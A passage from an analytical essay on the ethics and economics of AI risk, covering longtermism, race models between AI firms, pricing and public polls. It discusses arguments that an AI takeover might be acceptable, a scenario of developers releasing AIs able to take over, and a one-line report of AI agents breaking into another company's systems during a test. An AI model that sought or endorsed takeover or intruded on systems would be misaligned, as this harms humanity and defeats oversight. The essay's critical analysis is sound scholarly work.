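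This holds only if later years count almost as much as earlier ones. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but it fails at the 3% rate used in his later paper. At that rate, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of a good future by 26% and raises the chance of getting it only from 80% to 90%. If that future would be much better than life today, an immediate launch is therefore worth more. So a person can care equally about everyone who will ever live and still favour speed, if she gives less weight to later years.

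*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the argument more general. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill define as starting about a century from now. They apply the view to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money. For these decisions, they claim that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after the next hundred years than during them.

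They compare spending on the far future with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 people. In the smallest future they list, humanity stays on Earth for a million years and 10¹⁴ people live. A billion dollars spent preventing extinction would then save as many lives, in expectation, as the nets if it lowered the risk by one in 400 million. Their largest future, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way, contains 10⁴⁵ lives.

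Doubt about these figures doesn't weaken the argument much. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number about 100 times larger than in the smallest future. With 10¹⁴ future people, the 80-year-old should wait if his care weight is above one in a trillion.

### Does concern grow with numbers?

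The 80-year-old must apply his care weight of about 8 in a billion to each of ten billion people, so the weights add up to 77. Year for year, he has to care about future people as a whole 77 times as much as he cares about himself. The calculation assumes that his concern grows in proportion to their number, so that he cares twice as much about twenty billion people as about ten billion.

People's concern usually grows much more slowly than this. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may not think about human lives the way they think about birds, but Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1997. They asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save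 to deserve a grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. Respondents seemed to care about the proportion saved at least as much as the number.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only about 23% saw a bigger difference between losing 80% and losing everyone than between losing nobody and losing 80%. The figure rose to about half among people told to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely good future. Many people evidently don't think of future generations unless reminded, but give them a lot of weight once they do.

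Growiec and Prettner's model includes an exponent for how far concern grows with numbers. At 1, a population twice as large matters twice as much. At 0, only average welfare matters and the number of people makes no difference. Applied to the 80-year-old's choice, the exponent has an enormous effect:

| Exponent | Ten billion future people count as | Care weight above which he should wait |
|---|---|---|
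| 1 | 10 billion | 8 in a billion |
| 0.75 | 32 million | 2.4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.25 | 316 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | None, since it would have to exceed 1 |

At an exponent of 0.5, he still needs to care only slightly about each person. At 0.25, he must care about a future person about a quarter as much as he cares about himself, and few people care that much about strangers. The surveys measure how people respond to large numbers, not how they should respond. A total utilitarian would say the respondents were mistaken, because the ten-billionth person has as much to lose as the first.

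### Is the far future too uncertain to count?

Every row of the table is based on the assumption that waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the 80-year-old's care weight is one in a million and his concern grows in full proportion to the number of people affected, even a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would justify waiting. An error of that size in estimating the effect of a delay would therefore outweigh his entire personal stake. Nobody can estimate the effect that precisely, and even its direction is uncertain. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and if it raised the risk, concern for future generations would favour speed.

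Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on how one treats tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. This is a serious problem for a donor who hopes to lower the risk of extinction by one in 400 million. It is less serious for the choice between launching and waiting, because a fall from 20% to 10% is not tiny, though it is hard to know whether that fall would happen.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, reject the method itself. Their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, accepts that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. But it objects to using the same formula for the probability of an AI catastrophe as for the odds of a coin toss. Repeated tosses show how often a coin lands heads, whereas surveys about AGI collect personal judgements about something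 that has never happened. Multiplying such a judgement by trillions of future lives gives an answer that looks rigorous and outweighs any present concern.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against threats to civilisation. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists pay it far less attention. They admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research. Longtermists can accept this point, since anyone who cares about the far future has reason to count every route to disaster. The objection about rights is harder to reconcile with longtermism. If violating someone's dignity is wrong whatever the benefits to others, no number of future lives can outweigh it, and a sum of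 expected values cannot represent that.

AlgorithmWatch's other complaint is that imagined catastrophes draw money and attention away from people AI affects now, such as victims of discriminatory software, workers who train AI systems and communities near data centres. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar criticism and adds privacy and labour rights to the list. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But this is only one funder, and the figure doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone towards present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. Their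 result concerns public opinion, and politicians and donors may be less able to address several concerns at once.

### AI minds

A catastrophe seems worse if we care about future generations, because it would prevent people from ever being born. It could seem less bad if we also care about AI systems. If AIs took over and killed or disempowered humanity, they might go on to build their own civilisation, and their lives might have value too if they could be happy or suffer.

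Barnett uses this possibility to attack the usual utilitarian case for delaying AI, which combines the argument from *Astronomical Waste* with the claim that delay gives safety researchers more time. He replies that an asteroid could end civilisation, whereas after an AI takeover civilisation would continue under AI control. A utilitarian who is impartial between species has no automatic reason to prefer a future populated by humans. Barnett concludes that most people who make the case rely on an unstated preference for the human species. He compares a takeover to the replacement of one human generation by the next, in which everybody alive also dies.

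He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, and that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay because they expect AIs to lack consciousness or misaligned AIs to cause immense suffering. But he says that advocates of delay rarely provide evidence for either claim. Without it, he thinks the decision depends on the interests of people alive today, who stand to gain longer lives from AI. In his earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral perspectives and found a long delay clearly beneficial on only one, which he did not find compelling.

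Critics replied that Barnett had offered no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. An AI can pursue goals without feeling anything, and one critic asked whether a thermostat or a plant growing towards the light has preferences that matter. Another argued that people share genes and culture with their descendants, who will therefore probably care about many of the same things, while AIs may not. Barnett answered that developers will train AIs on human data, and that an AI future could be better or worse than a human one. Since nobody knows which, he sees no reason to assume it would be worse.

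His position requires the future after an AI takeover to have almost exactly the same expected value as the alternative, or a higher one. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the value of a billion-year future, by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*. A delay that lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points is therefore worthwhile unless the AI future would be at least 99.99999% as valuable as the alternative. If the AI future would be better, a total utilitarian should want the takeover.

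Uncertainty about which is better is also a reason to wait, if people could use the time to find out. They might learn whether AIs are conscious, or how to build ones whose lives go well. A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* pointed out that someone with Barnett's views should be excited about handing most resources to a carefully constructed successor with broadly reasonable moral views. Such a successor could be far better than whatever AI happened to escape control, so even an impartial utilitarian who is happy for AIs to inherit the universe has a strong reason to care which AIs do.

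Barnett also doubts that ordinary people care much about the survival of the species. He imagines two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies peacefully, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He suspects most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the first is far better for everyone alive, so the choice shows only that people wouldn't make that sacrifice for the species. A fairer test would give the living the same lives in both scenarios and ask whether humans or aliens should come after them.

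### Utilitarians inside AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats the idea that AIs could replace humanity as an immediate danger. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of the essay, attributes it to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The essay claims that many AI developers are total utilitarians or lean that way. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, giving AIs nearly everything would maximise total well-being. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describing a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%.

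A utilitarian would lose very little by accepting this compromise, so utilitarianism gives almost no reason to want humans dead. The essay replies that nobody can control the outcome that precisely. In its example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians at an AI company release AIs that can take over because they expect those AIs to make better decisions. These utilitarians would be willing to risk human extinction even if they didn't want it.

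The evidence that people at these companies think this way is weak. The only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than people, and that another 5% would accept it because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These are not survey results, and the essay uses them to support a claim about AI leadership even though they cover AI professionals in general.

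The essay also lists personal connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who helped found two of the movement's main organisations and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was married to MacAskill. Marriages and shared houses are weak evidence of whether someone would risk human extinction, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse taking that risk.

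The essay's quotations don't fill the gap. The bluntest come from people such as the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whom the essay classes as an accelerationist, someone who values intelligence and progress above well-being. The essay also quotes Tom Davidson on AI takeover, but he works at a research institute and was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* complains that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value for much of the effective altruism movement. If this is true, the movement the essay warns about is also a major source of support for caution. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one reader described effective altruists as almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. Another noted that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being, so even someone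 who wanted happy AIs to inherit the universe would first have to work out how to control what they value. The person who shared the essay disagreed with its conclusions but accepted that some effective altruists sometimes think the way it describes.

As an alternative to utilitarianism, the essay proposes eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to the person judging, so family members get high weights and strangers and AIs get low ones. A reader objected that people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race, so the rule might justify favouring them. According to this reader, a table in the eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If billions of strangers count for little more than a dog, ten billion future people are unlikely to count for 77 times as much as the 80-year-old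 himself, unless a great many are his descendants. With those weights, he should launch now and accept the 20% risk, although the essay recommends eigenism as a protection against human extinction.

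## Why might AI firms accept risks that the public would refuse?

The owners of an AI company may accept a risk that most people would refuse because they would receive a larger share of the gains, or because the harm would fall mostly on outsiders. They may fear that a rival will win if they hold back. They may also believe the danger is smaller than most people think, or care more about what AI could achieve. None of these reasons requires unusual moral views, such as a wish for AIs to inherit the universe.

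### An owner and a citizen

Suppose that going faster raises a company's chance of winning a prize worth 100 to its owner by 20 percentage points, but also raises the probability of a catastrophe by 1 point. Everyone, including the owner, would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The owner's expected gain is 0.20 × 100 = 20 and his expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so his expected net gain is 10 and he accepts the risk. A citizen with no share of the prize has the same expected loss and no gain, so she would refuse it, even though she and the owner agree about the probabilities and would lose the same amount in a catastrophe.

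The citizen would break even if she owned half of the prize, but at most two people can each own half. If a million citizens shared the prize equally, each would gain 0.00002 in expectation, so dividing up the company's shares can't win over the public. Benefits that many people can enjoy at once, such as a new medicine or cheaper goods, could do so if they were worth more than 10 to each person.

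Even owning half of the company might not be enough. If the extra 20 points are taken from a rival's chance of winning, a citizen who owned half of both companies would gain nothing when one overtook the other. The same is true of anyone whose pension fund holds shares in the whole industry.

An extra liability of more than 1,000 in a catastrophe would change the owner's mind, because a 1% chance of paying 1,000 adds 10 to his expected cost. Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, but charging him 10 in advance for going faster would have the same effect on his decision.

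If going faster raises a company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the risk of a fatal catastrophe by 1 point, someone who faces no liability breaks even when the catastrophe would cost them twenty times the prize. For an engineer whose shares would be worth $5 million if her company won, going faster is worth $1 million in expectation. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the extra risk of death costs her $100,000. She would refuse only if she valued her life at more than $100 million.

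### The other causes, one at a time

This owner differs from the citizen only in his share of the gains. To isolate the other causes, assume instead that faster development brings everyone, including the owner, benefits worth 8. Each person still loses 10 from the added risk, so the owner and the citizen would both be worse off by 2 and would both refuse.

If the catastrophe were an economic collapse and the owner's wealth protected him from half of the harm, he would lose only 5 and go ahead, for a net gain of 3. Companies already impose smaller harms on outsiders, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

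Different beliefs can have the same effect. An owner who thinks that going faster adds half a point of risk also expects to lose 5, so he goes ahead too. Errors in such estimates don't cancel out when anyone can act alone. Suppose five developers estimate the added risk at 0.5, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the true figure is the average, 1. With benefits of 8, going faster is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.8 points of risk. Four developers hold back, but the most optimistic one goes ahead and exposes everybody to the risk. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Different values can also lead an owner to go ahead. If he agrees with the citizen about the risk, but making a historic discovery is worth an extra 3 to him, he expects a net gain of 1.

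Competition works differently, because it can lead an owner to do something he wishes nobody would do. Return to the prize of 100 and suppose that two companies each have an even chance of winning it. If one goes faster, its chance rises to 70% and its rival's falls to 30%. If both do, their chances stay even and the catastrophe probability rises by 2 points. Each owner then faces these results, compared with both companies staying slow:

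| | Rival stays slow | Rival goes faster |
|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | 0 | −30 |
| Go faster | +10 | −20 |

Each company does better by 10 if it goes faster, whatever its rival does, so both speed up and both owners end up at −20. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both the owners and the citizen would oppose speeding up the whole industry.

A company with no rival would stay slow, because it would win the prize anyway and going faster would only bring the prize sooner. At a discount rate of 3%, having the prize a year earlier is worth about 3, which is less than the 10 lost to the added risk.

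Competition can cause harm even when the AI industry's combined interests match the public's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy AI too early in this case. The danger is greater when their systems are technically similar. But competition can also cause delay, because each company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.

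### Building what one fears

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) argues that many people would want to use an AI system they knew might destroy humanity, even if they cared about humanity's survival.

In one of Grace's examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that giving work and money to AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, and she objects to that. But her own case adds very little to the problem, and she won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid contributing. Ordinary customers can therefore add to a risk that they would oppose as voters.

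In another example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it threatens humanity, but calling off the project would badly damage his career. He values humanity's future highly, though less than ten times as much as his career. Even if he valued it ten times as much, a 1% chance of losing it would matter to him only as much as losing a tenth of his career. He would deploy the model if calling it off would damage his career more than that.

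These results come from low care weights. Grace points out that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. Neither example requires competition or a mistaken belief. Competition makes matters worse, because a person who expects others to deploy the same system anyway will think that holding back protects nobody. The argument is most convincing when the catastrophe is decades away, because the person can enjoy the benefits first. If it could come within a few years, his own life is at risk, so the potential harm to him is no longer small.

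### When shared ruin cancels out

One might expect competitors to stop if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which they would not. Two players, which Tan treats as states such as the United States and China, can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe. Otherwise it causes global ruin, which costs each player D. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, so the payoffs are:

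Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100 (V), the leader's cost is 10 (I), the loss from ruin is 1,000 (D), and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Both expect a loss, but each would rather lead because the leader's loss is smaller. They will race for any AGI worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if V is above (10 + 200)/0.8 = 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from ruin would widen this region, because the upper limit would rise to 512.5 while the lower one stayed at 12.5.

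The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys with the same chance of ruin, so waiting can't save anyone. A nuclear standoff is different because both sides survive if neither strikes, so a more destructive war gives each side more reason to wait. In the example, if the rival had only a 50% chance of deploying, the expected loss would be 100 from waiting and 130 from leading. A player should lead only if it thinks the rival is at least 65% likely to deploy.

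Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the decision before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

A player's belief that its own AGI is safer than its rival's can intensify the race. If it thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects deploying first to cut the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. If the cost of ruin, D, is 1,000, that reduction is worth 100, enough to justify spending 10 to deploy an AGI that is worth nothing in itself. Tan calls this bonus the saviour premium. It grows with the cost of ruin, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals may each believe that their own AGI is safer, but at least one of them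 must be wrong.

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 2,000 in the example, would prevent any deployment that wasn't good for the two players together. A liability of D would be enough to stop a player from deploying when it expected to lose by doing so, even before counting the penalty. The factor of 2 is the number of players. If each player were a company and the calculation included everyone on Earth, the liability needed would be billions of times D. Tan accepts that nobody could put up even 2D as security, but smaller liabilities would still narrow the suicide region.

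### Does it matter how many companies compete?

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are more dangerous than ten. In his model, each company chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but if any company loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A company's chance of winning depends on the relative strength of its AI and on a parameter α, and when α is high, a small lead makes winning almost certain.

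The risk of catastrophe depends only on the company with the loosest restrictions. A company with tighter restrictions can therefore loosen them to match without adding danger. The company that values winning most determines how loose the restrictions are, and the others match it, however much their owners fear a catastrophe.

The table uses Polborn's formula to show the probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome, assuming that risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. As in the example of the owner and the citizen, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

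| Number of companies | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single company takes no risk because it will win anyway. With two, each has a strong reason to get slightly ahead. With ten, a slight lead is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the company that causes it ("dead is dead", in Polborn's words), so each has less reason to take risks. Much worse outcomes are also stable. If every other company has abandoned all restrictions, a company that keeps its own lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

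A later model, co-written by Polborn, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more companies divide the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

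When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, according to Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. As in Tan's model, the result depends on the assumption that leaving the race offers no protection.

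The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources makes AI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. With few companies, they can also lower the risk because each company can spend more on safety, but above the critical number they increase the risk.

The two models differ on how the number of companies affects risk because they describe different choices. In Polborn's earlier model, safety means accepting a weaker AI, and the least careful company sets the risk for everyone. In the later model, safety uses up resources that could have gone toward faster development, and new companies divide the existing pool of resources instead of adding to it. Nobody has shown which description fits the AI industry better, so neither model settles whether another competitor would make AI more dangerous.

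Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest itself and how much from an externality between companies. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake, but each company counts only its own share of the loss. The model covers AI's advance from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

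Removing the contest closes more than 90% of this gap if Gan does it before removing the externality, but less if he does it afterwards. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

These figures illustrate the model and aren't measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research. He then made the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour, so the contest accounts for whatever impatience and the externality can't explain. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the assumed behaviour isn't stable however strong the contest is.

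### Can rivals stop together?

In the example with two companies, suppose that a catastrophe costs an owner 3,000 instead of 1,000, so that each percentage point of risk costs 30. If each company that speeds up adds one point of risk, it gains 20 and loses 30 by doing so. Neither company then has a reason to speed up, whatever its rival does, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that one fast company creates all the added risk and a second fast company adds none. An owner still loses 10 by going faster than a slow rival, but he gains 20 and adds no danger by joining a rival that is already going faster. Each owner will therefore hold back only if he trusts the other to do the same.

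Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem of trust in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two companies keep improving their technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading technology is and comes only from further development. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

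Each company compares the growth in its future profits with the risk of disaster. If another year of development would raise those profits by 10% and carry a 4% risk of disaster, the company continues. It would stop only when the risk reached 10%. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that once it stops, its rival will have no reason to continue. This is the opposite of Tan's result because when one company stops, the other does too, and because a company that stops still has benefits to enjoy.

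The result weakens if each company is slow to learn what the other is doing. With a long enough delay, it can be stable for both companies to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, either stopping immediately or racing until disaster can be stable. Faster detection can do harm at these levels, since each company may then wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

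*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies can miss the right moment to pause. In its model, safety knowledge improves over time, and two companies can choose to pause if their AI is more capable than current knowledge can make safe. Equally advanced companies pause if their AI is slightly beyond the safe level, but race if it is far beyond it.

AI companies that stop in time by their own standards may still stop too late for the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies lose only their profits in a disaster, so they accept a 9% risk of one for a 10% rise in profits. A citizen who owned no shares would want them to stop much earlier.

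Some critics argue that even the racers don't benefit from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma but argues that those payoffs are wrong. It claims that racing leaves less room for caution, that the advantage of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, also disputes the argument that a country must build AGI because its rivals will. In the example where the risks add up, the critics are right if an owner would lose more than 2,000 in a catastrophe or if going faster adds more than 2 points of risk. If both figures are below those limits, the owner gains from racing.

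### Builders would die too

One argument for trusting AI companies is that their owners and staff would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction. Unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of his own pollution, they couldn't escape the harm. Young engineers also have more years of life to lose than most of the public. Perhaps the public should be reassured if the people who understand the technology best choose to risk their own lives on it.

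People who build dangerous technologies have also set strict limits for themselves. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction that would destroy all life on Earth. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

Greed explains only part of the danger. Most people want cures for disease, cheaper goods and longer lives, so they would accept some risk from AI even if a single cautious developer offered these benefits without any competition. If going faster brought each citizen benefits worth more than 10, she would choose it for the same reason as the owner.

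But two people who face the same loss can have different reasons to risk it. The owner in the example could lose as much as the citizen, but he goes ahead because only he gains 20. His own death is also only a tiny part of the harm. If eight billion other people each have an expected loss of 10 and gain nothing, they lose 80 billion in total, while his net gain is 10. He would refuse if he valued each person's loss at more than one eight-billionth of his own and his concern grew in proportion to the number of people. But concern usually grows much more slowly than the number of people affected.

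People who want the benefits of AI may not want them as fast as a race would deliver them. In Gan's scenario, a common speed limit delays the end of the transition by 51 months, during which about 3.2% of the world's population would die at current rates. Even if AI could have saved all of them, the delay would on average save more lives than were lost to it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 3.2 percentage points. Gan's limit cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 71 points, so a much less effective limit could still be worth the wait, though not for the oldest people.

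Competition weakens the reassurance further. A developer who expects a rival to launch the same dangerous system faces death either way, so his fear of dying gives him no reason to hold back. A developer's willingness to risk his life also shows only that he considers the danger acceptable. Compton relied on a calculation that put the chance slightly below his limit. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the result depended on whether the physicists were using the right model. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

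The argument also applies only to harms that reach the builders. If AI drives down other people's wages or breaks into another company's computers, the builders don't share the losses, and their profits may rise at the same time.

### What should a company that cares about outsiders charge?

A company's owners could choose to consider other people's gains and losses as well as their own, and leading AI companies claim to do so. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out how this choice should affect the price of an AI system that can do people's jobs. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

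They start from the Lerner rule, the standard formula for the price that maximises a monopolist's profit, and add a term M for the company's motives:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price, MC is the marginal cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. A company that wants only profit has an M of 1. If its marginal cost is $10 and ε is 2, it charges $20.

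Concern for total welfare lowers M, because the profit-maximising price excludes some customers who would pay more than the system costs to run, and serving them creates value. Concern about inequality raises M if the AI replaces poorly paid workers and lowers it if the AI replaces well-paid ones. Concern about disrupting people's jobs always raises M, though by less as workers have time to adjust.

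This example uses invented weights to show how these motives interact, leaving inequality aside. In this example, concern for welfare lowers M by 0.4, while concern about disruption raises M by 0.4 at first and has no effect later.

| What the company cares about | Price at first | Price later |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Profit and welfare | $14.29 | $14.29 |
| Profit and stable jobs | $33.33 | $20.00 |
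| All three | $20.00 | $14.29 |

Lehr and Restrepo find a similar pattern in American data. For each of 525 jobs, they imagine an AI that can do the work at half the cost. In every case, the gain in efficiency far outweighs the concern about inequality, because the losses don't fall mainly on low-paid workers. A company that cares about profit and welfare should therefore charge less than the profit-maximising price, while one that cares about profit and job stability should charge more than that price in the short run. A company that values welfare and stability equally should charge close to the profit-maximising price at first and move towards marginal cost later.

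Their conclusion goes against proposals to tax AI to protect workers. A monopolist already keeps its price high, which limits how much AI people use and protects some jobs at customers' expense. A tax would raise the price further. This argument depends on the company having few competitors. When several companies sell similar systems, competition has already lowered the price, and concerns about inequality and job losses matter more.

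Lehr and Restrepo consider only AI that poses no existential risk. If each unit sold also imposed expected harm on outsiders, a company maximising total welfare would set its price at marginal cost plus that harm. With a marginal cost of $10 and harm of $4 per unit, it would charge $14, which is less than the profit-maximising price of $20. With harm of $15, it would charge $25, which is more.

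## What do the public, experts and AI firms say about the balance?

People who work on AI stand to gain more from it than most outsiders and, as we would expect, they judge it more favourably in surveys. One of the widest gaps concerns work. In 2024, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23% of US adults. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and became well known through Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

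Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, using a panel recruited from random home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts it had found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. The experts include university researchers and company staff, and the expert results represent only those who replied.

The question was about how people do their jobs. Pew asked separately whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected that it would. Since 73% of the experts expected better work, at least 12% must have expected both better work and fewer jobs (73 + 39 − 100).

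Experts were also far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on medical care (84% against 44%), the economy (69% against 21%) and the United States as a whole (56% against 17%). But 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, and the two groups were about equally worried that AI will give people false information.

### Polls of the American public

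Small changes in wording can greatly alter a poll result, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys that word the question differently. It includes only random-sample surveys, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

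In all five surveys, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The table includes three of these surveys. Its last two rows come from one of them, which ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The table also includes a separate poll of registered voters by NBC News (2026).

| Pollster | Date (2026) and sample | What people had to judge | Negative | Positive |
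|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June, 3,488 adults | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| NBC News | February to March, 1,000 registered voters | Whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 57% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac | March, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |
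| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for them personally | 49% | 50% |

The share of people who view AI positively depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it. In the ABC News poll, nearly everyone chose a side, and people split evenly on whether AI is good for them. When Pew asked people in 2024 whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 43% expected harm, 24% expected benefit, and a third were unsure.

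The trend also depends on the question asked. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share who are more concerned than excited hardly changed between August 2024 (51%) and June 2026 (52%).

The NBC News question comes closest to asking about expected value, because people had to weigh the benefits against the risks. But it doesn't specify the risks, so voters may have had different ones in mind, such as losing their jobs, fraud or human extinction.

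### Catastrophe and speed

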